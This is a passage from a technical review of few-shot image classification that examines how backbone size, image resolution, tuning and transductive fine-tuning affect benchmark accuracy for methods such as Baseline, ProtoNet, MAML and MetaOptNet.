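where σᵢ is the average distance of the vectors in class *i* from their centre and *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between two centres. For each class, the index takes the neighbour it overlaps with most, and lower values are better. It fell as the backbone got deeper, for both base and novel classes.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The index divides the spread within classes by the distance between their centres, so it can fall without either class getting tighter. Two classes that each have a spread of 1 and whose centres are 4 apart score 0.5, and moving the centres 8 apart halves the score. More importantly, the index was measured only on CUB, so there are no values for the mini-ImageNet features, where the 5-shot gap widened.

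A better test changes the spread while holding the backbone fixed. In *Unraveling Meta-Learning*, Goldblum, Reich and colleagues (2020) added to ordinary training a penalty that grows with the ratio of within-class to between-class variance. On mini-ImageNet at one shot, the penalty raised accuracy from 48.39% to 50.39% on a wide four-layer network and from 56.18% to 59.38% on ResNet-12. At five shots, the gains were 1.3 and 1.4 points, respectively.

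Reducing the relative spread raises accuracy, as the proposed mechanism requires. However, it helped the larger network at least as much as the smaller one, which is hard to reconcile with the claim by Chen and colleagues that within-class variation is "not as critical" on deeper backbones. ResNet-12 apparently still had plenty of within-class variation to remove.

Goldblum and colleagues also proved a guarantee for the two-class, 1-shot case. If the two classes' variances add up to less than a fraction ε of the variance of the pooled data, a simple linear classifier is right with probability at least

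$$1 - \frac{32\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

The bound guarantees better accuracy than a coin toss only when ε is below 1/65, so it confirms the direction of the effect but is too loose to predict real accuracies.

MAML does not fit the explanation. Goldblum and colleagues found variance ratios of 3.94 and 3.70 in the features of two MAML models, against 3.35 for an ordinarily trained network of the same design. MAML's classes were looser, but it still beats Baseline on Conv-4 in all four settings of the 2019 grid. The margin is very small at five shots on mini-ImageNet. MAML probably does well despite its looser classes because it adjusts the backbone itself to each episode, so its features do not have to be tightly grouped by class beforehand.

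Which classes are tightly clustered also matters. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Negative Margin Matters*, varied the margin, a value subtracted from the correct class's score during training. A positive margin separated the base classes more strongly, as intended, but also increased the spread within novel classes, apparently because images of one novel class were drawn towards the clusters of several base classes.

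A negative margin had the opposite effect. With the ResNet-18 backbone unchanged, it raised accuracy on novel classes from 54.51% to 60.25% at one shot and from 75.70% to 80.07% at five shots. Results on base and novel classes can therefore move in opposite directions. In CUB, the base and novel classes are all birds, which may be why the Davies–Bouldin index improved for both sets.

### From mini-ImageNet to birds

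To test the effect of larger differences between training and test classes directly, Chen and colleagues trained all six methods on the 100 classes of mini-ImageNet and tested them on the novel bird classes of CUB. They used ResNet-18 and five shots. The middle column below gives the methods' accuracy when they were trained on birds instead.

| Method | Trained on CUB (%) | Trained on mini-ImageNet (%) | Loss |
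|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 82.85 | 65.57 | 17.3 |
| Baseline++ | 83.58 | 62.04 | 21.5 |
| ProtoNet | 86.64 | 62.02 | 24.6 |
| RelationNet | 84.05 | 57.71 | 26.3 |
| MatchingNet | 84.45 | 53.07 | 31.4 |
| MAML | 83.47 | 51.34 | 32.1 |

Baseline goes from last place to first. The gap between the best and worst methods is 14.2 points, compared with 3.8 when training on birds with the same backbone. The choice of method can evidently still matter with a deep backbone.

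Chen and colleagues attributed Baseline's success to adaptation. Baseline trains a new classifier for each episode, while ProtoNet and MatchingNet apply a fixed rule to features trained for that rule on other kinds of images. Chen and colleagues suggested that Baseline++ fell behind Baseline because reducing the variation within each base class made its features less adaptable.

They then let the specialised methods adapt more. For MatchingNet and ProtoNet, they froze the features and trained a new softmax classifier on the support images. They gave MAML 100 update steps instead of the usual few. RelationNet works on grids of features and cannot use a softmax classifier directly, so they split the support images and fine-tuned its comparison network on them.

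MatchingNet and MAML improved greatly, especially when moving from mini-ImageNet to birds. RelationNet gained less, and ProtoNet sometimes got worse when base and novel classes were similar. The MatchingNet result is the most informative because its features stayed the same, so much of its lost accuracy must have come from the classification rule. MAML's extra steps also change the backbone, so its result does not separate the effect of the features from that of the classification rule.

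Baseline does not always outperform the specialised methods when the domain changes. In another test, Chen and colleagues trained on handwritten characters from many non-Latin alphabets and tested on English letters and digits. With Conv-4 and one shot, Baseline reached 63.94% and the specialised methods between 70.43% and 75.55%. At five shots Baseline was still last, but by only about one point. They attributed this result to the lack of augmentation, which may have let the baselines overfit the base classes. The small backbone could be just as important, and no run tests the two factors separately.

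Ordinary training can do better than Baseline here. Bin Liu and colleagues reached 69.30% on the bird test with the same ResNet-18 by adding a negative margin to a standard linear classifier. This is 3.7 points higher than Baseline, though their optimiser settings differed as well as the training loss.

### Image size, tuning and repeatability

The most obvious flaw in the grid is that the residual networks use 224-pixel images, while the Conv networks use 84-pixel images. Averaged over the six methods, 5-shot accuracy on mini-ImageNet is 64.3% on Conv-4, 65.9% on Conv-6, 71.5% on ResNet-10 and 71.3% on both ResNet-18 and ResNet-34. Most of the improvement comes between Conv-6 and ResNet-10, where the images also get larger. More than tripling the depth from ResNet-10 to ResNet-34 does not raise accuracy further.

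Yinbo Chen and colleagues measured how much the extra detail can matter. They started from the 2019 code for Baseline++ on ResNet-18 and changed one setting after another. (They list 51.75% as the published starting score, but that is the score for Baseline.) Their modified version scored 56.06% at one shot with true 224-pixel images. When they shrank the images to 84 pixels and enlarged them again, so that the network did the same computation with less detail, accuracy fell to 50.49%.

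That loss of 5.6 points is about the same as the grid's average 1-shot gain of 5.7 points from Conv-4 to ResNet-18. The grid's gains from "depth" combine the effects of depth, residual connections and sharper images. The loss was measured for one method after several other changes, so it doesn't show that image detail explains the entire gain.

All six methods received the larger images, so image size alone cannot explain why some gained so much more than others. Li and colleagues ran four of the six on three backbones with 84-pixel images throughout, which provides a check on this. Their 5-shot results on mini-ImageNet are below.

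| Method | Conv-4 | ResNet-12 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 63.96 | 76.18 | 74.44 |
| Baseline++ | 65.47 | 75.31 | 75.36 |
| ProtoNet | 68.56 | 74.20 | 75.16 |
| RelationNet | 66.76 | 69.25 | 71.27 |

Baseline again starts last but overtakes RelationNet on both residual networks. Moving to ResNet-18 raises Baseline's accuracy by 6.0 points more than RelationNet's, compared with 8.5 points more in the 2019 grid. With ResNet-12, the difference is 9.7 points. The interaction in the worked example therefore still appears when image sizes are equal, though its magnitude depends on the network and the training recipe.

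The evidence that the gap widens is weaker. Among these four methods, the best and worst differ by 4.6 points on Conv-4, 6.9 on ResNet-12 and 4.1 on ResNet-18. Much of the 10-point gap in the 2019 grid comes from MAML, which Li and colleagues did not run on residual networks.

MAML's poor results may also reflect how Chen and colleagues tuned it. They gave all methods nearly the same settings, which is fair in one sense but may not suit every method equally well. Ye and Chao found in *How to Train Your MAML to Excel in Few-Shot Classification* that MAML needs many more update steps per episode than it usually gets.

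ProtoNet was also at a disadvantage in the grid, where it trained on 5-way episodes and scored 64.24% on Conv-4 at five shots. With 20-way training it scored 66.68% in the same code, which would have put it in first place, just ahead of RelationNet.

The shared settings did not favour the baselines either. When Yinbo Chen and colleagues replaced Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent, using a higher learning rate and larger batches, 1-shot accuracy with ResNet-12 rose from 53.59% to 59.19%. Wei-Yu Chen and colleagues used the validation classes to choose the best training checkpoint for the specialised methods, but trained the baselines for a fixed 400 epochs. Better tuning would probably have changed several rows of the grid, though it is hard to predict which would have changed most.

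Scores also vary between training runs, and the confidence intervals don't include this variation. In the notes to their code, *CloserLookFewShot implementation*, Chen and colleagues respond to users whose results differed from the paper's by 1 to 2 points on mini-ImageNet and 4 to 5 points on CUB. They attribute the mini-ImageNet differences to random variation between runs and say the paper's CUB figures may come from different stages of training.

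The CUB scores also seem to have changed between versions of the paper. Bin Liu and colleagues copied eight of them for the specialised methods on ResNet-18, and all eight differ by up to 1.5 points from those in the table above or its 1-shot counterpart. A discrepancy of 4 to 5 points is as large as the whole gap between methods on CUB with ResNet-34, so the ranking there is unreliable. But it is much too small to explain Baseline's 20-point rise on the same dataset, and the discrepancy of 1 to 2 points on mini-ImageNet is small compared with the 8.6-point interaction.

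## A fine-tuned baseline on a wide residual network

The simple baselines in the 2019 grid kept their backbones frozen during test episodes. Dhillon and colleagues also began with ordinary supervised training, but they used the much larger WRN-28-10 and fine-tuned all 36 million parameters separately for each episode. When it also used the unlabelled query images, this baseline beat the published 1-shot scores on all four benchmarks they tested, though many of those scores came from smaller networks.

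### From base classes to a test episode

The first stage is the usual supervised training on all the base classes with cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. It also uses label smoothing and mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels in the same proportion.

The trained network outputs one score for each base class. Most few-shot systems discard the layer that produces these scores and use the feature vector below it. Dhillon and colleagues instead feed the scores into a new classifier, so the system represents an image of an unseen class by how strongly it resembles each base class. They did this because earlier research had found that the final scores group images by class more cleanly than the lower layers do.

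The new classifier gets its starting weights from the support set. Let *z*(*x*) be the vector of base-class scores for image *x*, with negative values set to zero. For each novel class *k*, the program averages *z* over the support images and scales the result to length 1:

$$w_k = \frac{\bar z_k}{\|\bar z_k\|}, \qquad \bar z_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{x_i \in S_k} z(x_i)$$

It then scores a query image by the cosine of the angle between *z*(*x*) and each *w*ₖ. This "support-based initialisation" closely resembles ProtoNet's rule, but uses angles instead of distances, and it works as a classifier before any fine-tuning.

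The classifier's confidence is very low, though. Neither vector has negative entries, so every cosine lies between 0 and 1. Even if a query image has a cosine of 1 with the right class and 0 with the other four, the softmax gives the right class a probability of only *e*/(*e* + 4), or about 40%.

Fine-tuning then adjusts Θ, which stands for all the weights of the backbone and the new classifier together, to lower this loss:

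$$L(\Theta) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{(x,y)\in S} -\log p_\Theta(y \mid x)}_{\text{cross-entropy on the support set}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N_q}\sum_{x\in Q} H\big(p_\Theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)}_{\text{entropy on the query set}}$$

Here *S* and *Q* are the support and query sets, *N*ₛ and *N*_q are the numbers of images in them, and *H*(*p*) = −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ is the entropy of a prediction. Entropy is high when a prediction spreads its probability over many classes. A prediction of 60% for one class and 10% for each of the other four has an entropy of 1.23. With 90% for one class and 2.5% for each of the others, the entropy is 0.46.

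The second term needs no labels, and its value is the same whichever class gets the 90%. It can still help because it favours a classifier that is confident about all the query images together. Boudiaf, Masud and colleagues (2020) explain in *Transductive Information Maximization For Few-Shot Learning* that this keeps the boundaries between classes away from regions dense with unlabelled images.

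Plain fine-tuning uses only the first term, and transductive fine-tuning uses both. Both run for 25 rounds per episode, and each transductive round makes one small update per term. Dhillon and colleagues chose the settings on 1-shot validation episodes from mini-ImageNet and kept them for all four benchmarks. They report that tuning the balance between the two terms for each benchmark would have added 1 to 2 points.

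They also plotted the base-class scores for one mini-ImageNet episode before and after. The support images hardly moved, while most of the query images moved towards the support image of their own class. Accuracy rose from 64% (48 of 75 images) to 73.3% (55 of 75).

### What the labels add and what the query images add

The table gives results for WRN-28-10 trained on base classes only, with MetaOptNet on ResNet-12 for comparison.

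| Benchmark (accuracy, %) | Initial classifier | Plain fine-tuning | Transductive fine-tuning | MetaOptNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-ImageNet, 1-shot | 56.17 | 57.73 | 65.73 | 62.64 |
| mini-ImageNet, 5-shot | 73.31 | 78.17 | 78.40 | 78.63 |
| tiered-ImageNet, 1-shot | 67.45 | 66.58 | 73.34 | 65.99 |
| tiered-ImageNet, 5-shot | 82.88 | 85.55 | 85.50 | 81.56 |
| CIFAR-FS, 1-shot | 70.26 | 68.72 | 76.58 | 72.0 |
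| CIFAR-FS, 5-shot | 83.82 | 86.11 | 85.79 | 84.2 |
| FC-100, 1-shot | 36.82 | 38.25 | 43.16 | 41.1 |
| FC-100, 5-shot | 49.72 | 57.19 | 57.57 | 55.5 |

On mini-ImageNet at one shot, fine-tuning on the labelled images adds 1.6 points and using the query images adds another 8.0. At five shots, the labelled images add 4.9 points and the query images add 0.2, which is well within the margin of error. On the other benchmarks, too, the query images help more at one shot and the labelled images help more at five. Averaged over all four benchmarks, the labelled images add 0.1 points and the query images add 6.9 at one shot, compared with 4.3 and 0.1 at five.

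With one labelled image per class, the initial classifier already labels every support image correctly, so the first term of the loss can do little except raise the classifier's confidence. Dhillon and colleagues conclude that using the query images is "vital for the few-shot setting", but their table supports this only at one shot.

Plain fine-tuning uses the same information as MetaOptNet, and its backbone has about three times as many parameters. At one shot it still trails MetaOptNet by 4.9 points on mini-ImageNet, 3.3 on CIFAR-FS and 2.9 on FC-100, and is about level with it on tiered-ImageNet. At five shots the two are level on mini-ImageNet, and plain fine-tuning leads by 1.7 to 4.0 points on the other three. So on three of the four benchmarks, the baseline leads MetaOptNet at one shot only because it uses the query images as a group, which MetaOptNet does not.

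Later transductive work also finds larger gains at one shot than at five. *Training-Free Spectral Transductive Refinement for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Classification* (2026) compares its method with its own initial classifier on the same frozen ResNet-18 and reports tiered-ImageNet gains of 5.4 points at one shot and 0.9 at five.

### How dependable the query gain is

Transductive fine-tuning helps even with a small query set. With one query image per class instead of 15, it scored 66.94% on mini-ImageNet at one shot, against 59.62% for plain fine-tuning. Both networks had also trained on the validation classes. Dhillon and colleagues suggest that the network can specialise in the few images it has to classify.

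Other teams' experiments give more reason for doubt. The entropy term has a bad solution: a network that assigns all 75 query images to the same class with full confidence brings it to zero. Boudiaf and colleagues guard against this with a third term, which rewards predictions that spread evenly over the classes when averaged over the query set. They tested the terms separately on ResNet-18, with these 1-shot results on mini-ImageNet:

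| Terms in the loss | Only the classifier changes (%) | The whole network changes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 60.7 | 60.8 |
| Cross-entropy and entropy | 35.3 | 62.7 |
| All three | 73.9 | 67.2 |

The two-term loss performs very badly with a frozen backbone. Boudiaf and colleagues think that fine-tuning the whole network in small steps prevents this collapse, partly because layers such as batch normalisation keep predictions from becoming extreme. Even then, the entropy term adds only 1.9 points, compared with 8.0 on WRN-28-10. The loss function alone evidently does not produce the 8-point gain, but it is hard to know which difference between the set-ups matters, because they differ in backbone, classifier input and how sharply the classifier converts scores into probabilities.

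Veilleux, Boudiaf and colleagues (2022), in *Realistic Evaluation of Transductive Few-Shot Learning*, re-ran the method on WRN-28-10 alongside simple classifiers that treat each query image separately, all starting from the same trained network. Under the usual conditions, transductive fine-tuning scored 66.1% on mini-ImageNet at one shot, close to the original result, and 84.2% at five. A nearest-class-mean rule on normalised features scored 66.2% at one shot. Using the query images and fine-tuning together therefore gave no advantage over that rule at one shot, but added 1.8 points at five.

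That study mainly set out to remove another convenience of the benchmarks, whose query sets all contain exactly 15 images of each class. Veilleux and colleagues kept the total at 75 images but drew the class proportions at random. Transductive fine-tuning fell to 60.4% and 76.2%, below all three simple classifiers they ran on the same network. The weakest of these scored 62.2% and 81.9%.

The accuracy clearly depends on the balance of the query images, although one can compute the loss for any set of images and, as Dhillon and colleagues had pointed out, it does not require balance. Batch normalisation may be part of the reason, since fine-tuning also updates it on the query images. Veilleux and colleagues found that normalising with the statistics of an unbalanced query set lowers accuracy.

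In standard episodes, the query set also contains exactly the same classes as the support set. When *Towards Practical Few-Shot Query Sets* (2022) dropped this assumption, the accuracy of seven leading transductive methods fell.

Researchers still use the entropy term, now usually with a safeguard against collapse. *Language-Aware Information Maximization for Transductive Few-Shot CLIP* (2025) pairs it with the same kind of spreading term to adapt CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. On mini-ImageNet, the original benchmark, *Unbiased Max-Min Embedding Classification for Transductive Few-Shot Learning* (2025) reports 82.55% and 88.64% with WRN-28-10, which is 16.8 and 10.2 points above the transductive baseline with the same architecture.

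### Taking the baseline apart

Dhillon and colleagues ran most of their ablations, tests that change one component at a time, on networks trained on the validation classes as well as the base classes. The extra classes add 2.4 points at one shot and 2.0 at five shots on mini-ImageNet, so most rows below are not comparable with the base-class results above.

| Transductive fine-tuning on mini-ImageNet | Validation classes in training? | 1-shot (%) | 5-shot (%) |
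|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | Yes | 68.11 | 80.36 |
| WRN-16-4 as backbone | Yes | 63.28 | 77.39 |
| Frozen backbone | Yes | 58.38 | 75.46 |
| No mixup | Yes | 67.06 | 79.29 |
| Features in place of base-class scores | Yes | 64.20 | 81.26 |
| Full version | No | 65.73 | 78.40 |
| Features in place of base-class scores | No | 62.55 | 78.89 |

The first comparison is the most direct evidence on backbone size. WRN-16-4, with 2.7 million parameters, is about a thirteenth the size of WRN-28-10. The larger network scores 4.8 points higher at one shot and 3.0 points higher at five shots. On tiered-ImageNet, the differences are 3.8 and 2.6 points. Both networks use the same settings, which makes them easier to compare, but nobody checked whether those settings favour the larger one.

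Backbone size affects accuracy, but WRN-16-4 does well for a small network. With transductive fine-tuning, its 1-shot accuracy is within a point of the 64.09% that MetaOptNet reaches with the same training classes and over four times the parameters, though the fine-tuning also uses the query images. On WRN-16-4, transductive fine-tuning beats the paper's re-run of ProtoNet by 6.0 points at 1-shot and 2.1 at 5-shot.

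Dhillon and colleagues conclude that freezing the backbone "restricts performance", and it appears to lower accuracy the most. But the frozen version scores almost the same as the initial classifier, which gets 58.47% and 75.56% with the same training classes, so fine-tuning the classifier alone had almost no effect.

The step size probably explains this. Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, here 0.00005, at each update, so 50 updates move it by at most about 0.0025. Each class's weight vector has length 1 and 80 entries, one per training class, so a typical entry is about 0.11 and can change by only about 2%. Changes this small can still alter the output when they occur in millions of backbone weights at once.

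The ablation therefore shows that adaptation happens in the backbone under these settings. A frozen backbone is not always worse, since one gave the best 1-shot result in the ResNet-18 experiments of Boudiaf and colleagues.

Mixup adds about one point of accuracy. Using base-class scores instead of features has a larger effect, raising 1-shot accuracy but lowering 5-shot accuracy. When the classifier uses the ordinary features of a network trained only on base classes, 1-shot accuracy drops to 62.55%, about the same as MetaOptNet's 62.64%. The baseline's 3-point lead on mini-ImageNet therefore depends on both the base-class scores and the query images.

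### Thousands of base classes

Dhillon and colleagues also reported the first few-shot results on ImageNet-21k, the 14.2-million-image collection from which mini-ImageNet ultimately comes. They trained WRN-28-10 on the 7,491 classes with more than 1,000 images each and tested it on episodes of up to 160 classes drawn from 13,007 rarer ones.

| Classes per episode | 1-shot: initial / fine-tuned (%) | 5-shot: initial / fine-tuned (%) |
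|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.20 / 89.00 | 95.73 / 95.20 |
| 20 | 69.48 / 69.66 | 84.77 / 84.21 |
| 160 | 40.57 / 40.46 | 61.93 / 60.11 |

Fine-tuning, which here includes the query images, adds almost nothing to accuracy. The largest gain is 1.8 points, and each score has a confidence interval of about that size because there were only 80 episodes. At five shots, fine-tuning slightly lowers accuracy for every number of classes. The loss is clearest with 160 classes, even though the team had already scaled down the entropy term, which grows with the number of classes and had been outweighing the cross-entropy.

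The initial classifier is about 20 points more accurate at 5-way 1-shot than on tiered-ImageNet, with the same network design and image size. Dhillon and colleagues credit the larger number of training classes. This is plausible, but the test classes changed too, and five classes drawn from 13,007 may be easier to tell apart. Either way, it is hard to judge the quality of a backbone's features from its parameter count without also knowing what it was trained on.

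### Meta-Dataset

The next table compares the baseline, trained on ImageNet classes, with the best score Triantafillou and colleagues had obtained on each of Meta-Dataset's ten image collections using any method trained on the same classes.

| Collection (accuracy, %) | Best earlier score | Initial classifier | Plain fine-tuning | Transductive fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 50.50 | 60.05 | 60.42 | 60.53 |
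| Omniglot (handwritten characters) | 63.37 | 76.32 | 80.73 | 82.07 |
| Aircraft | 68.69 | 61.99 | 70.08 | 72.40 |
| Birds | 68.79 | 80.16 | 81.46 | 82.05 |
| Textures | 69.05 | 74.31 | 79.92 | 80.47 |
| Quick Draw (sketches) | 51.52 | 58.75 | 56.10 | 57.36 |
| Fungi | 39.96 | 48.29 | 48.43 | 47.72 |
| Flowers | 87.15 | 91.23 | 91.78 | 92.01 |
| Traffic signs | 66.79 | 53.44 | 60.79 | 64.37 |
| MSCOCO (everyday objects) | 43.74 | 43.84 | 43.77 | 42.86 |

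Transductive fine-tuning leads on eight of the ten. Two of its largest leads, on ImageNet and Omniglot, should count for little, because Dhillon and colleagues drew the classes for those episodes uniformly at random. The original procedure, as Triantafillou and colleagues describe it, takes all the characters of an Omniglot episode from a single alphabet and the classes of an ImageNet episode from one branch of the category tree, often a narrow one. Dhillon and colleagues describe it as nearly the opposite, picking classes that are far apart and therefore easy to distinguish. Random sampling should make both kinds of episode easier and so favor the baseline.

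On the other eight datasets, the best earlier scores average 62.0%, the initial classifier 64.0%, plain fine-tuning 66.5% and transductive fine-tuning 67.4%. Ordinary training with no adaptation already beats the earlier average, and using the query images adds less than a point to plain fine-tuning. Plain fine-tuning helps most on aircraft and traffic signs, adding over 7 points, and makes almost no difference on fungi or flowers. It seems most useful where the ImageNet features fit the new images badly, although the sketches are an exception.

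These results do not test the weakness that Veilleux and colleagues found, because Meta-Dataset's query sets contain equal numbers of each class.

### The cost per episode

A 1-shot episode with 75 query images takes 20.8 seconds with transductive fine-tuning and 0.07 seconds with ProtoNet on the same WRN-28-10. At these rates, a standard test of 1,000 episodes would take almost six hours on one GPU with fine-tuning and 70 seconds with ProtoNet. Fine-tuning takes 4 seconds per episode if there is only one query image per class. On WRN-16-4, an episode with all 75 query images takes 2.85 seconds with fine-tuning and 0.04 seconds with ProtoNet.

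Dhillon and colleagues accept this limitation and say they wanted a reference point for accuracy. The initial classifier is as fast as ProtoNet, which makes it the obvious choice on ImageNet-21k. Using query images is not the slow part, since Boudiaf and colleagues left the backbone frozen and cut the time for a 5-shot episode on WRN-28-10 from about 21 seconds to 2.2, or to 0.12 with a faster solver. They reported higher accuracy in both cases.

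### The objection about backbone size

At the end of their paper, Dhillon and colleagues address the objection that their baseline outperforms existing methods because of its large backbone, and that a fair comparison would use the same backbones as those methods. They reply that papers in the field routinely claim modest gains while using different architectures, and that WRN-28-10 was already common. On Conv-4 and ResNet-12, they judge the baseline comparable to or better than most published methods.

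The first part of this reply explains why they made the comparison but doesn't make it fair. The second part is more useful because it points to competing methods on the same network, including LEO. With validation classes included for both, plain fine-tuning scores 2.1 points lower than LEO on mini-ImageNet at one shot and 2.3 points higher at five. On tiered-ImageNet, the two are level at one shot, and plain fine-tuning leads by 4.6 points at five. Backbone size cannot explain those 5-shot leads, though a better training recipe might.

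Dhillon and colleagues add that, in their experience, specialised methods are hard to tune on large networks, and they suspect this is why so many papers used small ones. If so, a large backbone would help simple baselines more than specialised methods, and giving both the same large backbone would not remove that advantage.

Published ProtoNet scores on WRN-28-10 differ enough to suggest that something is hard to get right. *A Novel Lightweight Multi-Scale Branching Encoder for Few-Shot Image Classification* (2026) quotes 55.85% and 68.72% on mini-ImageNet, from work by Gidaris and colleagues. Wang, Chao and colleagues (2019), in *SimpleShot*, quote 62.60% and 79.97% from another team. ProtoNet on ResNet-12 scored 59.25% and 75.60% in the runs of Lee and colleagues. Moving to a network three times as large therefore either lowers ProtoNet's one-shot score by more than 3 points or raises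 it by more than 3, depending on which WRN-28-10 result one uses.

Results from simple classifiers vary nearly as much. Wang and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 normally on the base classes and classified query images by the nearest class mean, with no fine-tuning. Raw features gave 57.26% at one shot, about the same as plain fine-tuning. Scaling each feature vector to length 1 raised this to 61.22%, and subtracting the average base-class vector before scaling raised it to 63.50%, a total gain of 6.2 points with the same network.

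The same table lists FEAT, a specialised method that adapts the support vectors to one another, at 65.10% on WRN-28-10. That is only 0.6 points below transductive fine-tuning, which, unlike FEAT, uses the query images as a group.

Changes to training can shift the scores just as much. *Charting the Right Manifold* (2019) added an extra task to ordinary training, such as predicting how far an image had been rotated, and in most cases gained 7 to 8 points over Baseline++. The gains were larger on deep backbones like WRN-28-10.

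Plain fine-tuning on WRN-28-10 reached high 5-shot accuracy without simulated episodes, which refutes the idea that training on them is necessary, regardless of the backbone used. The results do not show how much the backbone and the method each contribute, because the MetaOptNet scores all come from ResNet-12. Backbone size is certainly not the whole explanation, since the simple baseline of Tian and colleagues, on ResNet-12, scores 62.02% (1-shot) and 79.64% (5-shot) on mini-ImageNet, above plain fine-tuning on WRN-28-10 in both settings. Training MetaOptNet on WRN-28-10 with the same recipe would allow a comparison with plain fine-tuning on the same backbone.

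## Simple baselines on small standard backbones

Dhillon et al. ran their own baseline on Conv-4 and ResNet-12, but did not try MetaOptNet on WRN-28-10. Tian et al. and Wang et al. tested even simpler baselines on Conv-4 and larger networks. On residual networks, these baselines compete well with the specialised methods of their time. On Conv-4, whether they do depends on the baseline, because the training recipe and the final classifier can change the score as much as changing the backbone does.

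### Transductive fine-tuning on Conv-4 and ResNet-12

Each cell below gives the accuracy of the initial classifier, plain fine-tuning and transductive fine-tuning, in that order. Transductive fine-tuning also uses the query images. The backbones were trained only on the base classes.

| Benchmark (accuracy, %) | Conv-4 | ResNet-12 |
|---|---|---|
| mini-ImageNet, 1-shot | 50.69 / 49.43 / 50.46 | 54.21 / 56.67 / 62.35 |
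| mini-ImageNet, 5-shot | 66.07 / 66.42 / 66.68 | 70.58 / 74.80 / 74.53 |
| tiered-ImageNet, 1-shot | 58.42 / 57.45 / 58.05 | 66.39 / 64.45 / 68.41 |
| tiered-ImageNet, 5-shot | 73.98 / 73.96 / 74.24 | 81.93 / 83.59 / 83.41 |
| CIFAR-FS, 1-shot | 61.77 / 59.74 / 61.73 | 65.69 / 64.66 / 70.76 |
| CIFAR-FS, 5-shot | 76.40 / 76.37 / 76.92 | 79.95 / 82.13 / 81.56 |
| FC-100, 1-shot | 36.07 / 35.46 / 36.62 | 35.51 / 37.52 / 41.89 |
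| FC-100, 5-shot | 48.72 / 49.43 / 50.24 | 48.26 / 55.39 / 54.96 |

Subtracting the initial classifier's score from the transductive one gives these 1-shot gains, in points:

| Benchmark | Conv-4 | ResNet-12 | WRN-28-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-ImageNet | −0.2 | +8.1 | +9.6 |
| tiered-ImageNet | −0.4 | +2.0 | +5.9 |
| CIFAR-FS | 0.0 | +5.1 | +6.3 |
| FC-100 | +0.6 | +6.4 | +6.3 |

On Conv-4, transductive fine-tuning makes no measurable difference at one shot, since each score has a confidence interval of 0.5 to 0.7 points. At five shots it adds 0.7 points on average, compared with 3.4 on ResNet-12 and 4.4 on WRN-28-10.

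The apparent value of a bigger backbone therefore depends on the method used with it. On mini-ImageNet at one shot, moving from Conv-4 to WRN-28-10 adds 5.5 points to the initial classifier and 15.3 points to the transductive version. The extreme case is FC-100, where the initial classifier scores 36.07% on Conv-4 and 36.82% on a network with about 320 times as many parameters. With plain fine-tuning at five shots, the same move adds 7.8 points. FC-100 takes its novel classes from different broad categories than its base classes, so resemblance to the base classes may be of little help in classifying a new image until fine-tuning has changed the network.

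It is hard to tell why fine-tuning fails on Conv-4, because Dhillon and colleagues kept the training and fine-tuning settings they had used for WRN-28-10. The learning rate is an obvious suspect. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η at every update, so one update lowers the loss by about

$$\Delta L \approx \eta \sum_{i=1}^{P} |g_i|$$

where *g*ᵢ is the gradient for weight *i* and *P* is the number of weights. *P* is about 113,000 for Conv-4 and 36 million for WRN-28-10. Unless the gradients are much larger in the small network, the same learning rate changes its predictions far less.

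This cannot be the whole explanation. Plain fine-tuning lowers all four 1-shot scores on Conv-4, by 0.6 to 2.0 points, so the updates are big enough to do some harm. Mixup and label smoothing may also suit a large network better than one with little capacity to overfit. Conv-4 features can benefit from query images, since Transductive Propagation beat ProtoNet by 6.1 points on the same network. Retuning the baseline for Conv-4 would show how much of the failure comes from the settings.

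Dhillon and colleagues call transductive fine-tuning "a sound baseline for a variety of backbone architectures". They say its results are comparable to or better than the best published results on each backbone, except for those of Transductive Propagation on Conv-4. Transductive Propagation beats it on mini-ImageNet by about 5 points with one shot and 3 points with five shots.

There are other exceptions. On Conv-4 at five shots, ProtoNet's published score is 68.20%, 1.5 points above the baseline's 66.68%, and sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the difference. At one shot, the baseline leads the published ProtoNet by 1.0 point but trails the Conv-4 re-run by Lee and colleagues by 3.0. On ResNet-12 at five shots, the baseline's 74.53% is below both TADAM (76.7%) and Transductive Propagation (75.64%). At one shot, it leads TADAM by 3.9 points and Transductive Propagation by 2.9, though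 TADAM, unlike the baseline, does not use the query images as a group.

Transductive fine-tuning does better on the other benchmarks. It beats all six Conv-4 ProtoNet scores that Tian and colleagues list for tiered-ImageNet, CIFAR-FS and FC-100, by 1.3 to 6.2 points. The baseline as a whole can fairly be called "sound", but "comparable or better" is too strong for 5-shot mini-ImageNet. On Conv-4, nearly all of the baseline's accuracy comes from the supervised training and the initial classifier, so a researcher with that backbone could skip the fine-tuning.

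### Logistic regression on frozen features

Tian and colleagues train the backbone with supervision on mini-ImageNet as a single 64-way classification problem, then keep it frozen and ignore the unlabelled query images. Training it to separate every class from every other seems to matter, because 1-shot accuracy on ResNet-12 fell from 62.02% to 58.53% when they split the classes among several smaller problems with separate output layers.

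For each test episode, the baseline makes five randomly altered copies of every support image, scales the feature vectors to length 1 and fits a logistic regression. On mini-ImageNet with a ResNet-12, logistic regression on the raw features scores 58.74% at one shot. Scaling raises this to 61.56%, and the extra copies raise it to 62.02%.

An optional extra step is self-distillation. A new network with the same architecture trains from scratch on the same images, but learns from the old network's predictions as well as the labels:

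$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,L_{\text{labels}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{new}},\, p_{\text{old}})$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new network's class probabilities are from the old network's. For a picture of a goat, the label gives only the class, while the old network's probabilities also indicate that the picture looks more like a horse than an airplane. Tian and colleagues repeat the step once more on every benchmark except tiered-ImageNet, choosing the number of repeats on the validation classes.

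| 1-shot / 5-shot (%) | Conv-4 | Conv-4, distilled | ResNet-12 | ResNet-12, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-ImageNet | 55.25 / 71.56 | 55.88 / 71.65 | 62.02 / 79.64 | 64.82 / 82.14 |
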